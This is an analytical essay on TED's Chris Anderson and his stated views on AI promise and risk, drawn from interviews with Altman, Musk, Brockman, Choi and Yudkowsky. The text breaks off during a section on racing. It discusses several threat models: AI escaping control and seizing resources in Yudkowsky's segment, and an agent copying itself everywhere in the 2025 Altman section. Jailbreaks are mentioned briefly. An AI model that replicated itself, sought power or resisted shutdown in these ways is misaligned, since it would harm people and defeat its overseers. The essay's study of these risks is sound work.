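# Chris Anderson of TED on the promise and danger of AI

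## Who Chris Anderson is and what he said about AI before ChatGPT

Chris Anderson (born 1957) is a British-American publisher who ran TED, the nonprofit behind the TED conferences and the short online lectures known as TED Talks, from 2001 until he handed over its leadership in 2025. During that time he interviewed many of the people who build artificial intelligence and some who warn against it. His own views on the technology's direction, potential benefits and risks are harder to identify than his guests' because he usually asks the questions.

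Anderson was a magazine publisher before he took over TED. According to TED's biography of him, he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, trained as a journalist, edited one of Britain's early computer magazines, and in 1985 founded Future Publishing with a bank loan of $25,000. In 1994 he moved to the United States and built a second company, Imagine Media, which published *Business 2.0* and created the video game site IGN. At their peak the merged companies employed 2,000 people. The dot-com crash followed, and in 2001 his private foundation bought TED, then a yearly gathering in Monterey, California. Five years later he began putting the talks online for free. By the time of the biography, people were watching them about a billion times a year.

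That audience is probably reason enough for the builders of AI to accept his invitations. Bronner's *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk's 'Boring' TED Talk* (2017) opens with Anderson welcoming Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, back to TED. Anderson's view of the conference's purpose also suits people with a new machine to show. In TED's *Steven Johnson wants to know how enlightenment happens* (2022), a podcast conversation with the science writer, Anderson described TED's main goal as creating, or at least spreading news of, the "adjacent possible". The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman coined the phrase for the limited set of changes that a system can reach from its present state. Anderson's example was Jeff Han's demonstration of a touchscreen at TED. Han spread two fingers, a photograph grew, and the audience gasped. Anderson credits that technology with making the iPhone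 possible, and the iPhone with making many other things possible.

People confuse the words of TED's Chris Anderson with those of another Chris Anderson, who was born in London in 1961. The second Anderson joined *Wired* magazine in 2001 and was its editor-in-chief until 2012. He wrote *The Long Tail*, co-founded the drone maker 3D Robotics, and also posts about AI. Both men made their names in technology magazines, so the subject of a remark rarely shows which of them made it. A quotation attributed only to "Chris Anderson" is unreliable until someone has checked the account or occasion it came from.

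### How to read an interviewer

Interviewers say many things they don't believe, either exaggerating to provoke an answer or voicing the views of absent critics. Anderson's remarks therefore need sorting by how much they reveal about him. His conversation with Johnson has examples of each kind, though they concern the internet and TED because AI didn't come up.

A *direct statement* is something Anderson asserts about AI in his own voice, or a text he signed. A comparable statement about the internet is easy to find. When Johnson asked him where he stood after the early enthusiasm, Anderson replied that he "definitely was shocked by, depressed by" many of the developments since about 2015.

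A *premise of a question* is a claim that Anderson takes for granted in order to ask something. A few minutes earlier, he had asked Johnson how his optimism had fared over the years, on the premise that a hopeful story about technology was very easy to tell until about 2010 or 2012. Premises are weaker evidence than direct statements because an interviewer may adopt one for a single question. In this case the premise did match Anderson's view, but we know that only because Johnson made him answer in turn.

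A *relayed worry* is a fear that Anderson puts to a guest as other people's, without saying that he shares it. He told Johnson that some people had expected free talks to wreck TED's business because nobody would pay for a conference they could watch at home. He went ahead anyway, and demand for the conference rose. A relayed worry can become a direct statement if he adds that he agrees, as he did when he mentioned that people hate seeing so much private capital piled up and added that "they're probably right". When he brings up a fear about AI, a clause like that would indicate that he shares it.

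Anderson's choice of guests is decent evidence that he, or the team around him, thinks a subject deserves an hour of the audience's time, but very poor evidence that he agrees with the guest. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to invite the head of an AI company, and so does someone who expects it to end in disaster and wants to hear that person answer for it. Anderson's stated reason for starting his podcast, *The TED Interview*, fits either motive. He told Johnson that talks are short and tidy while ideas are complicated and sometimes controversial, so he wanted the time to ask speakers what they actually meant. A guest list that stays lopsided for years can be slightly better evidence of his views, but even then a theme or a scheduling problem may explain the pattern.

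He and his guests repeatedly use four terms when they discuss AI. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *Concentration of power* means that a few companies or people decide, without a mandate, how AI changes everyone's life. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do, though definitions differ. Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, envisions a system with human-like intelligence, according to TED's notes to Legg and Anderson's *The transformative potential of AGI* (2023). *Agentic AI* carries out tasks by itself over many steps, for example on the internet, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions.

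### April 2021: Sam Altman and the case for optimism

Anderson interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2021. The interview was about AI and opened a season of *The TED Interview* on reasons for optimism. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI an everyday subject, in November 2022.

In TED's programme notes for *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021), the question is whether AI will drastically improve our lives or "destroy humanity as we know it". According to the notes, Altman argues for the good outcome and explains his company's "unusual new business model", presumably the arrangement OpenAI had at the time, in which a nonprofit controlled a company that capped its investors' profits.

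TED's *The race to build AI that benefits humanity*, the longer version of the notes, lists two sources of fear: the unintended harm that platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have already done, and the danger of creating technology we can't control. It doesn't list concentration of power. It touches on who runs AI only through OpenAI's business model, which it presents as part of the hopeful case.

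The episode notes don't establish Anderson's own position in 2021. They are promotional copy published by TED, with no quotation from Anderson and none of the questions he put to Altman. Even if he had written every word, the sentence about how easy it is to see why people are afraid relays other people's worry. Altman's optimism is no guide to Anderson's views either, because the season's theme decided in advance which side the guest would argue. The notes do establish that more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, the possibility that AI might destroy humanity was familiar enough at TED to serve as the hook for a podcast.

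### April 2022: two conversations with Elon Musk

A year later Anderson interviewed Musk twice within nine days. They recorded the longer conversation on 6 April at Tesla's new factory in Texas, the day before it opened. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022) reported that Anderson wanted a recording in case Musk couldn't make it to the conference. They also spoke live there on 14 April.

The factory conversation is the one that covers AI at length. Jennifer Sensiba summarised it in CleanTechnica's *A Future Worth Getting Excited About* (2022). Anderson asked Musk about a series of threats to humanity, starting with climate change and then AI. The order seemed to Sensiba to follow the problems Musk's companies aim to solve, so AI's place on the list reflects Musk's interests more than Anderson's. Musk was much gloomier about AI than about energy. He called for more government regulation,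 which he seldom does, and presented Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as a way to keep people from falling behind superintelligent machines and ending up in a "dystopian situation".

Sensiba thought the interview was a bit soft overall, but she found Anderson noticeably less easygoing once they reached AI. He pressed Musk on his forecasting record. Musk had promised for years that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves, and they still didn't. Musk conceded the point. He explained that progress had repeatedly looked fast until his engineers reached a "local maximum", a point where they could get no further without changing their approach.

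Judging by this account, Anderson's sharpest questions about AI in 2022 were about whether it would arrive when its builders said it would. He and his guest spent less time on its dangers. TED's chapter list for the video, reproduced in Video Highlight's *Elon Musk*, shows about eleven minutes on AI and self-driving cars and under three and a half on "Avoiding an AI dystopia", in a conversation of more than an hour. The risks of AI came up again when they discussed Tesla's planned humanoid robot and Neuralink, so the total time on danger was longer than that one chapter. Anderson may also have seen little need to press a guest who was already volunteering his fears.

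Loss of control did come up in the conversation. Video Highlight's bullet-point summary includes the risk that AGI might diverge from human interests, and a robot safety chip that nobody could alter remotely. The summary names no speaker for those points, so they aren't evidence of Anderson's views. The one idea about robots it attributes to him is optimistic: Tesla's robots could do some of the work of building a city on Mars, so that fewer people would have to.

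TED's description of the live conversation, which appears in TEDxTallinn's *Elon Musk talks Twitter, Tesla and how his brain works* (2022), is mostly about Musk's bid for Twitter, his regrets and how his mind works. CleanTechnica also lists the humanoid robot and self-driving software among the topics Musk discussed. Neither account attributes an opinion about AI to Anderson.

### June 2022: the handover to Steven Johnson

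The conversation with Johnson, from 23 June 2022, was Anderson's last as regular host of *The TED Interview*. Johnson was taking over and used part of the hour as an exit interview. It was the only time in these two years that anyone questioned Anderson at length about his own view of technology, and neither of them mentioned AI.

The omission is most telling near the end, when Johnson asked which newly opened door in the adjacent possible interested him most. Anderson chose the path to a sustainable planet, above all a massive expansion of clean energy, and predicted that "the biggest news" would come from there. This was about five months before ChatGPT. He had spent much of the previous year on Countdown, TED's climate conference, so climate was bound to be on his mind. His answer doesn't mean he thought AI harmless or unimportant, only that it wasn't the first thing he thought of when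 asked an open question.

His account of what went wrong with the internet is more relevant to AI. He said that platforms connected everyone and gave everyone a voice, then gave the biggest rewards to whoever attracted the most attention, and that a much deeper partisan divide followed "with no one intending it". TED's notes to the Altman episode had mentioned this kind of damage alongside the fear of AI a year earlier, but Anderson himself did not make the connection in June 2022. If he later argues that AI can do great harm through its incentives while everyone involved means well, he will be applying an argument he had already made about the internet.

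He also told TED's listeners what he means by optimism. He defines an optimist as someone who takes the stance that a good path forward exists and then pushes to open it up. He thinks this is a better use of the word than what most people mean by it, which is a hopeful feeling or a prediction that things will get better. He quoted with approval a speaker who didn't know whether the optimists or the pessimists were right about the future, but had noticed that optimists get things done. By this definition, Anderson could come to think a catastrophe from AI quite likely and still call himself an optimist, as long as he saw some way to avoid it.

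## 2023: the AI session at TED and the statement on extinction risk

TED2023 took place in Vancouver from 17 to 21 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and Anderson hosted a session devoted to AI. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) describes the session's six speakers. Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Sal Khan, who had built a chatbot tutor with OpenAI's help, made the hopeful case. The computer scientist Yejin Choi and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised how companies were building AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has researched AI safety since 2001, predicted that AI would kill everyone. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, wanted American technology firms to help their government prepare for AI warfare.

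From the stage, Anderson called the advent of AI "as significant as the advent of the internet" and the discussion of it "the most important conversation we will be having", according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*. He added, "For better or worse, we'd better get it right." Ten months earlier he had told Steven Johnson how much the internet's recent history had shocked and depressed him, so he probably meant "for better or worse" literally and did not intend the comparison with the internet as plain praise, as many technology publishers would.

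He also said that technologists, politicians or creative people couldn't hold this conversation on their own, because "everyone's future is being affected". This was the closest he came that day to objecting to concentration of power. But he wanted more people in the discussion, which TED already offers, and didn't say that they should have any power over what the companies release.

Most of his audience raised their hands to say that AI excited them, and most raised them again to say that it scared them, according to Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023). The consultants, founders and investors who go to TED may have leaned further towards excitement than the show of hands suggests. At a private dinner the next day, the host asked about 150 guests whether they were "only concerned" or "only excited", and one person chose concern while half the room chose excitement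 (Leberecht, *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, 2023).

### Greg Brockman and the argument from surprise

Brockman opened the session with a live demonstration in which ChatGPT suggested a meal, drew a picture of it, filled a shopping basket and drafted a tweet. ChatGPT chose the software for each step itself. This was an early, closely supervised form of agentic AI. Anderson then joined Brockman on stage. *跟TED演讲学英文* (2024), a Chinese guide to learning English from TED talks, reprints the transcript of their exchange.

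"It's amazing, but it's also really scary", Anderson began, and MediaPost used the remark as its headline. He had just asked who in the audience now felt they had to rethink the way they worked. At that moment he was probably thinking of upheaval, as he hadn't yet mentioned anything worse.

He introduced the worse fear by describing *emergence*, in which a large system behaves in ways that its parts, or a smaller version of it, don't. Single ants just run around, he said, but enough of them form a colony with behaviour of its own. Similarly, suburbs, cultural centres and traffic jams appear as the number of houses grows. Brockman gave an example from OpenAI's early days. A colleague trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, a task that seems to be about spelling and grammar, and the model turned out to be as good as any existing system at telling favourable reviews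 from unfavourable ones. Brockman's other example was ChatGPT's arithmetic. It could add two 40-digit numbers, a sum it can't have memorised, so it had learned something general. But it hadn't quite learned addition, because it often failed when one of the numbers had 35 digits.

Anderson's argument then runs:

1. As a model grows, it gains abilities that smaller models lacked.
2. Its makers can predict some of these abilities, but others surprise them.
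3. So one of the surprises could be terrible.

He stated the first two steps more or less as his own views. He introduced the third as "one of the big fears" and asked, "Why isn't there just a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging?" He was relaying a worry there, but he built the case for it himself, which suggests he took it seriously.

The argument doesn't establish that something "surprising" will be "terrible". Traffic jams are also emergent, but they are only a nuisance. The first two steps show that nobody can rule out a dangerous surprise. To show that the risk is *huge*, Anderson would also need reasons to expect that some of the surprising abilities will be dangerous and that someone, or the system itself, would use them to do harm.

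Brockman didn't address this gap, but he had already disputed the second step, saying that OpenAI was learning to forecast abilities. It had used models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than GPT-4 to predict how well GPT-4 would do on coding problems. This reply is valid but limited, because if nobody has thought to test for an ability, there are no results from smaller models to extrapolate from.

Brockman's main answer was to release the technology step by step, so that people can see what each model does, correct it, and build up a track record before they trust it with harder tasks. That's a sensible policy if dangerous abilities first appear in a weak form, and if people can see the mistakes and survive them. Brockman's own examples cast doubt on both conditions. OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-3, an earlier model, to spread misinformation and tip elections, but the most common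 abuse turned out to be Viagra spam. He meant this to be reassuring, but it also shows that the developers guessed wrong, which was Anderson's point. Mistakes can also be hard to see. Brockman had said in his talk that a parent who inspects only the floor of a child's room may be teaching the child to stuff the toys in the closet, and he conceded to Anderson that even a summary of a book is hard to check, since the checker has to read the book. Step-by-step release therefore deals with errors that people notice in time, but not with an ability that stays hidden or one that does irreparable damage the first time.

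Anderson's next objection was that if bad things do emerge, the model "is out there" already. He then said he had heard that OpenAI's founders meant it as a check on the big companies, able to slow the field down if necessary. In his own view, the opposite had "arguably" happened, because ChatGPT had left Google and Meta scrambling to catch up. He also raised a sharper charge, that OpenAI was forcing its rivals to release their own models "without proper guardrails" or go under. He explicitly presented this as the rivals' criticism, so it would be wrong to quote it as his own.

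The rivals' complaint had some basis. Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, acknowledged at TED a year later that ChatGPT's release had pushed Google to bring out its tools earlier. In 2023, Brockman answered that the alternative was to build something very powerful in secret, work out its safety afterwards and hope, a plan he said had always terrified him. His answer was an argument against secrecy and didn't address whether OpenAI had made everyone else hurry.

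Anderson then asked Brockman to imagine a box on a table. It very probably holds something glorious for your family and everyone else, but the small print gives a one percent chance that it is Pandora's box and will release unimaginable evils. Asked whether he would open it, Brockman replied "Absolutely not", and said he would rather have the box 500 years away than five. But he didn't think the choice was real, because chips and algorithms keep improving whatever any one company does. If nobody puts them together, unused capability builds up into an "overhang" that somebody eventually releases all at once, leaving the world no time to adjust. He therefore preferred many small steps to one large one.

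The overhang argument assumes that the stock would have grown at about the same speed without OpenAI. Anderson had just given a reason to doubt this, the scramble at Google and Meta, but instead of pressing it he summed up the view he thought Brockman wanted people to take. In this view, humanity had "birthed this extraordinary child", perhaps with superpowers, and everyone shared the responsibility to give it guardrails and teach it "to be wise and not to tear us all down". Anderson asked Brockman whether he had got this right, so the hopeful picture isn't evidence of his own view. Nor is the one percent figure, which he chose to make the puzzle work and never called an estimate.

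### Yejin Choi and Gary Marcus

Anderson had warned Brockman that critics later in the session would deny that these systems had any real understanding. When Choi made a version of that case, Anderson argued against her.

In *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Choi said that the largest models lacked common sense and that making them larger was a poor way to supply it. When asked how long thirty shirts take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, answered thirty hours. She compared relying on scale to trying to reach the Moon by making the world's tallest building an inch taller at a time.

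Anderson asked Choi how a child gains common sense, if not from more input and some human feedback. She replied that children form hypotheses and test them on the world. He then objected to her comparison of scaling up models to making a tall building taller. He said most people had experienced a "breathtaking acceleration" with language models, and each new level seemed to bring "what feels kind of like wisdom and knowledge". She agreed that scale had brought remarkable gains but said nobody yet knew whether it would be enough. Finally, he asked whether she could combine her work with OpenAI's.

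Anderson argued the critics' side with Brockman and the builders' side with Choi, so neither set of questions shows which side he was on. He was consistently impressed by how fast AI was improving, and counted himself among the people who had felt the acceleration. Someone with that impression has more reason both to fear AI's surprises and to hope for its benefits.

In April 2023 loss of control clearly interested Anderson more than concentration of power did. Choi said in her talk that only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, which left everyone else at their mercy. In her second answer she asked whether people would want models that "only a few can create and own". Anderson did not pursue the point, and his next question was about helping OpenAI. Axios noticed the same omission in the wider programme, where speakers had less to say about jobs or about AI favouring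 people who were already rich and powerful.

His questions to Marcus are harder to recover. TED's page for *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (Marcus, 2023) confirms that the two talked afterwards. Two machine-made summaries with the same title, from Video Highlight and TwinMind, agree on the topics, but Video Highlight's attributes part of the conversation to the wrong person, so neither can safely be used to quote Anderson. Anderson and Marcus discussed jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions, and whether human feedback might already give language models some of the explicit reasoning that Marcus said they lacked. If Anderson made that suggestion, which seems likely since it goes against Marcus's argument, it was nearly the same objection he had put to Choi.

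On regulation, Marcus wanted a neutral, nonprofit international agency for AI. He wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that he had also proposed this in an op-ed in *The Economist*. According to the summaries, there was a growing feeling, shared by some of the companies, that something like this was necessary. The summaries don't show whether Anderson agreed.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky's six minutes

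Anderson told the audience that TED had invited the next speaker, Yudkowsky, only days before, to add an even more urgent voice. Yudkowsky had heard on the Friday that he should come, and he spoke for six minutes without slides. The invitation is better evidence of Anderson's views than most, because the programme already had two critics and someone at TED still thought the warnings weren't strong enough. TED may have invited him partly for news value, since an open letter in March had asked AI developers to pause for at least six months and Yudkowsky thought that was far too short.

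He argued that nobody understands how modern AI systems work, that companies will eventually build one smarter than humanity, and that it won't want what people want. Scientists usually learn from failed attempts, he said, but here the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again. He called for an international ban on large training runs, which states would enforce even if acting against an unmonitored data centre risked war.

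Anderson first asked how an AI could get from the internet to commanding resources in the physical world. Yudkowsky said he couldn't predict what something smarter than him would do, but he gave a few possibilities, such as a virus that makes people easier to persuade. Anderson asked how that was likely, and why an AI would do it at all, given that it has no envy, jealousy or anger. Yudkowsky replied that it needs none of these, because a system that always seeks more of something, however trivial, will seek more material and energy. He said it may kill people as a side effect or to stop them from building a rival.

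This supplies the step missing from Anderson's argument to Brockman. If Yudkowsky is right, almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to use a dangerous ability. Anderson's doubts about motive suggest that he didn't take this for granted, and he neither accepted nor rebutted the answer.

In his last challenge, Anderson told Yudkowsky that some people in AI worried that someone with such strong views might advocate extreme responses and become "a very destructive figure". Anderson didn't say that he shared this worry, but he asked whether anything was justifiable to prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky answered that he was proposing agreements between states, ultimately backed by force, and that he opposed violence by individuals because it wouldn't work. Anderson closed by remarking that Yudkowsky was far from the only person to propose some kind of international reckoning over AI, which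 was friendly but fell short of an endorsement.

### The Statement on AI Risk

Six weeks later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, announced a one-sentence statement. *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Chris Anderson, listed as "Dreamer-in-Chief, TED", which distinguishes him from the former editor of *Wired* with the same name. The list doesn't give signing dates, and the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) doesn't mention him, so he may have signed at the launch or later. According to the release, the Center verified signatories by email or personal contact.

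Anderson's signature is better evidence of his views than anything he asked on stage, because it can't be attributed to an interviewer's technique. A person who signs the statement in good faith believes that AI could cause human extinction, and that the chance is large enough to deserve attention on the scale given to nuclear war.

The statement still commits Anderson to fairly little. It gives no date and no probability of extinction, and a signatory could think the probability quite low. A one percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eighty million expected deaths, so even the risk in the small print on Anderson's imaginary box would justify signing. The statement leaves open whether extinction would come from loss of control or from people who use AI as a weapon, and it doesn't mention concentration of power. It also doesn't require anyone to stop building AI. Hassabis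 signed it, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and Anderson's guest in 2021, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

His signature is therefore no evidence of whether he supported the pause letter of March 2023 or the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Both make demands that the one-sentence statement does not. The Center kept its statement short to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many people took them seriously. Those aims fit with what Anderson had just told a conference, that everyone needed to join the conversation.

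### TED AI, October 2023

In October, Anderson and the entrepreneur Sam De Brouwer hosted TED's first conference devoted entirely to AI, in San Francisco. The accounts cited here add little about his own views. The opening of Ars Technica's *At TED AI 2023, experts debate whether we’ve created “the new electricity”* (2023) includes only one remark of his, that the day held possibly "the most TED content in a single day" in the organisation's history. He also made what TED calls a "special appearance" in Hoffman and Scott's conversation *The evolution of AI* (2023), but TED's description doesn't include his words.

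The programme is slightly more informative. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who spoke there, describes an opening block that paired Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who sees AI as the solution to humanity's problems, with the physicist Max Tegmark, who expected machines to outsmart people within two or three years. Topol regretted that the two spoke separately instead of debating each other. Two of the other talks covered matters that Anderson had raised or dropped in April. The science communicator Liv Boeree spoke about unhealthy competition between AI companies, and Percy Liang of Stanford spoke about the power a handful of them were gaining.

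## April 2025: the interview with Sam Altman

Anderson interviewed Altman again on 11 April 2025, four years after their podcast episode, this time in front of the TED audience in Vancouver. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, according to VentureBeat (2025), and Altman said on stage that 500 million people used its products every week. The conversation lasted 47 minutes. Altman turned several questions back on Anderson, who had to state his own views more often than interviewers usually do.

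The two full transcripts differ on one of Anderson's remarks about AI. Coconote's *AI Future and Ethics*, which appears to follow TED's edited wording, has "I'm awed by it", while The Singju Post has "I'm bored by it". Anderson goes on to say that he can't wait to see where AI goes, so "bored" is almost certainly a transcription error.

### What excites him

Anderson began by showing the audience what he had made with OpenAI's tools. He gave a B-plus to an imagined scene of Altman sharing a shocking revelation at TED. A diagram of the difference between intelligence and consciousness had "genuinely astounded" him, and he thought a cartoon of Charlie Brown as an AI was "rather profound". Altman cautioned that there was no way to know whether the model was thinking that or whether it had just appeared many times in the training data.

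The day before the interview, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would remember a user's past conversations. Anderson asked it to tell him about himself and was astonished by the answer. He felt "a little bit queasy, but mainly excitement" at how much more useful this could make ChatGPT. He didn't explain the queasiness, but it was presumably about privacy, since he said he hoped the interests it listed were mostly fit to share.

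Halfway through, after a run of questions about danger, Altman said he could tell that Anderson was "not a big AI fan". Anderson denied it in his fullest direct statement of the interview. He said he uses AI every day and wouldn't want to be alive at any other time. He refused to divide people into fans and opponents, saying that you need "a passionate belief in the possibility" but mustn't let it seduce you, because "things could go horribly wrong". This is close to the optimism he had described to Steven Johnson in 2022. Despite his concerns, he was paying $200 a month for one of OpenAI's models and called it "a bargain".

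### Consent and payment for artists

The Charlie Brown cartoon led to Anderson's first objection. "At first glance this looks like IP theft", he said, and suggested that OpenAI had no deal with the *Peanuts* estate. The audience applauded. Altman answered that creative work would need some new economic model, but that the details were hard. He asked how anyone would divide the money, even if seven artists all agreed to let people use their styles.

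Anderson thought the bigger problem was the artists who hadn't agreed. In the opening session, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr had shown a talk that ChatGPT wrote in her style. According to the transcript in her *Speaking truth to tech gods* (2025), she accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on her work and personal data, and said "I did not consent". Anderson suggested that if a prompt names a person and the model uses that person's work, the person should get something for it. In principle, he said, OpenAI could work out what share of its subscription revenue should go towards each answer.

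Altman compared the model to a musician who has listened to songs since childhood and can't say how much each one contributed to a new song. Anderson replied that he was talking only about prompts that name someone. That's a good reply, because the name identifies whom to pay, and with a fixed fee per use, nobody would have to measure how much each artist influenced the result. Altman then said that a scheme for artists who opt in would be worth exploring. He also said that OpenAI's image generator already refuses to imitate named living artists, but this didn't help Cadwalladr, because ChatGPT had imitated her in text.

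Anderson's proposal covers too little, because it would pay only people named in a prompt. A user who asks for a talk in the style of "a furious British investigative journalist" would pay nobody, even if the model draws on the same articles it would use for a prompt naming Cadwalladr. She objected to the training itself, which happens before anyone types a prompt. Anderson did ask whether the tools should imitate only people who had consented, but he focused on the revenue share, which would pay some artists without letting any of them refuse.

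Anderson cared about this partly because he wants people to welcome AI. He said that creative people were among the angriest and most frightened, and that if they felt AI amplified their work instead of stealing it, humanity as a whole would embrace it more. He told Altman that the world should help OpenAI find a payment model quickly. VentureBeat later reported that OpenAI was working on a system to compensate artists, which is more than Altman had promised.

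### Why a good record isn't enough

Anderson asked Altman for the scariest thing he had seen inside OpenAI. Altman described moments of awe and denied that the company secretly had a conscious or self-improving model. He expected big risks from future models, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and self-improvement that leads to loss of control. He said OpenAI checks for these risks before release under its preparedness framework, which sets out the main categories of danger and how the company would measure and reduce them. Anderson then asked how many people had left the safety team, and why. Altman didn't know the number, but said that views on AI safety differed and pointed to OpenAI's track record.

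Anderson began, "But track record isn't the issue in a way", and Altman cut in, "No, it kind of is." Anderson said that the technology's power is growing exponentially and that "we fear" waking up one day to find the world ending. By saying "we", he included himself among the fearful. He argued that what matters is whether a company can plausibly say it has the means to shut things down quickly if it sees a danger.

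Anderson was right that past safety is weak evidence about much more powerful systems. OpenAI's record covers only the models it has already released, and it reveals little about the next one if that model can do things none of the others could. Altman answered, as Brockman had in 2023, that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them gradually while the stakes are low. A good record is some reason to trust OpenAI's habits, but very little reason to think the company could stop a dangerous system unless it has had to do that before.

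Altman agreed that being able to shut things down was important, but he didn't describe a mechanism, and Anderson moved on without asking for one. Anderson's standard is also incomplete, because an off switch helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and the system is still running where the switch can turn it off.

### A mission without an agreed definition

Anderson admitted that he was confused about AGI and asked why ChatGPT didn't count, since it could answer questions about anything. Altman said that it couldn't keep learning or get better at things it was bad at. It also couldn't do all the knowledge work that a person does at a computer, and he said he might accept that ability alone as a definition of AGI. When Anderson asked whether OpenAI had a clear definition internally, Altman joked that ten of its researchers would give fourteen definitions.

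Anderson said that OpenAI's original mission was to be first to AGI and to get there safely, and that now it couldn't say what AGI was. "That's worrying, though, isn't it?" he asked. Altman replied that the exact moment AGI arrives doesn't matter much. He said that models will keep improving, that people will apply the label at different points, and that the systems will then go far beyond anything anyone calls AGI and have to be safe at every step.

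Altman has the stronger argument on engineering, because a laboratory can test whether a model helps people make a bioweapon without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent. But Anderson's worry makes more sense as a point about accountability. If a company promises to do something special when it reaches AGI and also decides what counts as AGI, outsiders can't tell when it has to keep the promise. Anderson didn't develop the point, and he didn't notice that Altman had offered a fairly usable definition a minute earlier.

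### Agents that go too far

Anderson called AGI "a fuzzy thing" and said that agentic AI was the clearer turning point. He had tried to book a restaurant with Operator, an OpenAI agent that works on the internet. It could make the booking, but he declined to continue when it requested his credit card. He called Operator "an incredible superpower" and "a little bit scary". He cited Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who had told the conference that agentic AI was the thing to watch, because everything could go wrong once people give AI the power to act on the internet. Anderson asked Altman how OpenAI could release agents and still have guardrails that keep them from going too far.

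Altman first answered that nobody has to use an agent. Anderson objected that he could choose for himself, but someone else might send an agent out to "rewrite the internet". Altman accepted this and called agents the most interesting and consequential safety challenge OpenAI had yet faced. He also argued that safety and commercial success are increasingly the same thing, because people won't use an agent that might empty their bank account or delete their data.

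That argument works when the customer is the one who gets hurt, but Anderson's next example was a case where other people are. He imagined that open models are widely available and one person tells an agent to spread the idea that some group of people is evil. The agent might decide that it has to copy itself everywhere to do this. The customer would be satisfied while everyone else bore the harm, so the market would give nobody a reason to prevent it. The example also contains a version of Yudkowsky's 2023 answer to Anderson, since the agent has no malice of its own and copies itself only because copies help with the task.

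Anderson asked whether OpenAI had drawn red lines, and Altman again referred him to the preparedness framework. VentureBeat noted that Altman gave few specifics. Any company's framework would also have limited reach, since it doesn't bind people who download someone else's open model. Altman had said earlier that OpenAI would release a powerful open model, and that people would use it in ways he and Anderson might not like.

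### Moral authority and the Ring of Power

Anderson had asked o1-pro, the OpenAI model he was paying for, for the most penetrating question he could put to Altman. After two minutes it produced this one: since Altman was helping to create technology that could reshape the destiny of the species, who had granted him, or anyone, "the moral authority to do that", and how was he personally accountable if he was wrong? Altman said that Anderson had been asking versions of this for half an hour, and asked how Anderson would answer it.

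Anderson said he was puzzled by Altman and "kind of awed" by him. He had heard two stories about him. In one, Altman was a visionary who did the impossible with far fewer people than Google. In the other, he had abandoned openness for the allure of building something very powerful, and some people didn't trust him. Anderson asked what Altman's core values were and how they could give the world confidence that someone with so much power "is entitled to it".

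Anderson adopted the question only in part. He chose to put it on the screen and called it impressive, but in his own version he asked about Altman's character instead of his mandate. ChatGPT's question was who authorised Altman and what happens to him if he fails. A man with excellent values could still have no mandate and be impossible to remove. Anderson came closest to objecting to concentration of power in his premise that so much power needs a justification. He went further here than in 2023, when he did not take up Yejin Choi's remarks on the subject.

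Anderson next showed a picture of the Ring of Power, which corrupts those who carry it in *The Lord of the Rings*. He said Musk thought it had corrupted Altman. Anderson was probably referring to an interview of November 2023, but Business Insider's *Elon Musk thinks OpenAI may have made a dangerous discovery* (2023) reports milder words from Musk, who had mixed feelings about Altman and said the ring "can corrupt". Anderson added that one could say the same of Musk. He said everyone was wondering whether technology executives can still do the right thing as they grow richer and more powerful.

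Altman asked how he compared with other powerful executives, and Anderson called his personal conduct impressive. Altman then asked for one thing he had done that showed corruption. Anderson named OpenAI's move towards a for-profit model, which some people attributed to a desire for wealth, but immediately said he didn't think wealth was Altman's motive. He thought Altman wanted to build things that were "insanely cool". He worried about "the competitive feeling", because Altman could see others building the same thing, and that might make it impossible to develop AI at the right pace.

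That last remark explains why Anderson was so gentle about greed. He was reasoning about AI much as he had about the internet when he spoke to Johnson, with competition in place of the contest for attention. On this view, having a decent man at the head of OpenAI isn't much protection, because his rivals determine how fast he has to move.

Anderson never mentioned that OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and that Altman was back within days. This was a more relevant example for the question of how Altman is accountable if he is wrong.

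Anderson turned to Altman's baby son. Altman had written that he had never felt love like this, and Anderson said every parent knew the feeling, one that "humans have and AIs never will". He stated this confidently, though the question is disputed. He then imagined a button that would probably give the boy an unbelievable life but had a ten percent chance of destroying him. He had described the same choice to Brockman as a box, with odds of one percent. Altman wouldn't press the button, and said he didn't feel that his work was like that. Both men signed the Statement on AI Risk, so Anderson could have asked what odds Altman had in mind.

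### Racing and outside oversight

Anderson took his argument about racing from Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who had spoken that week. Anderson said Harris had argued that AI developers all believe advanced AI is inevitable and so try to win the race as responsibly as they can, and that this shared belief creates serious risk. He asked Altman whether he thought advanced AI was inevitable and whether everyone could agree to "slow things down a bit."

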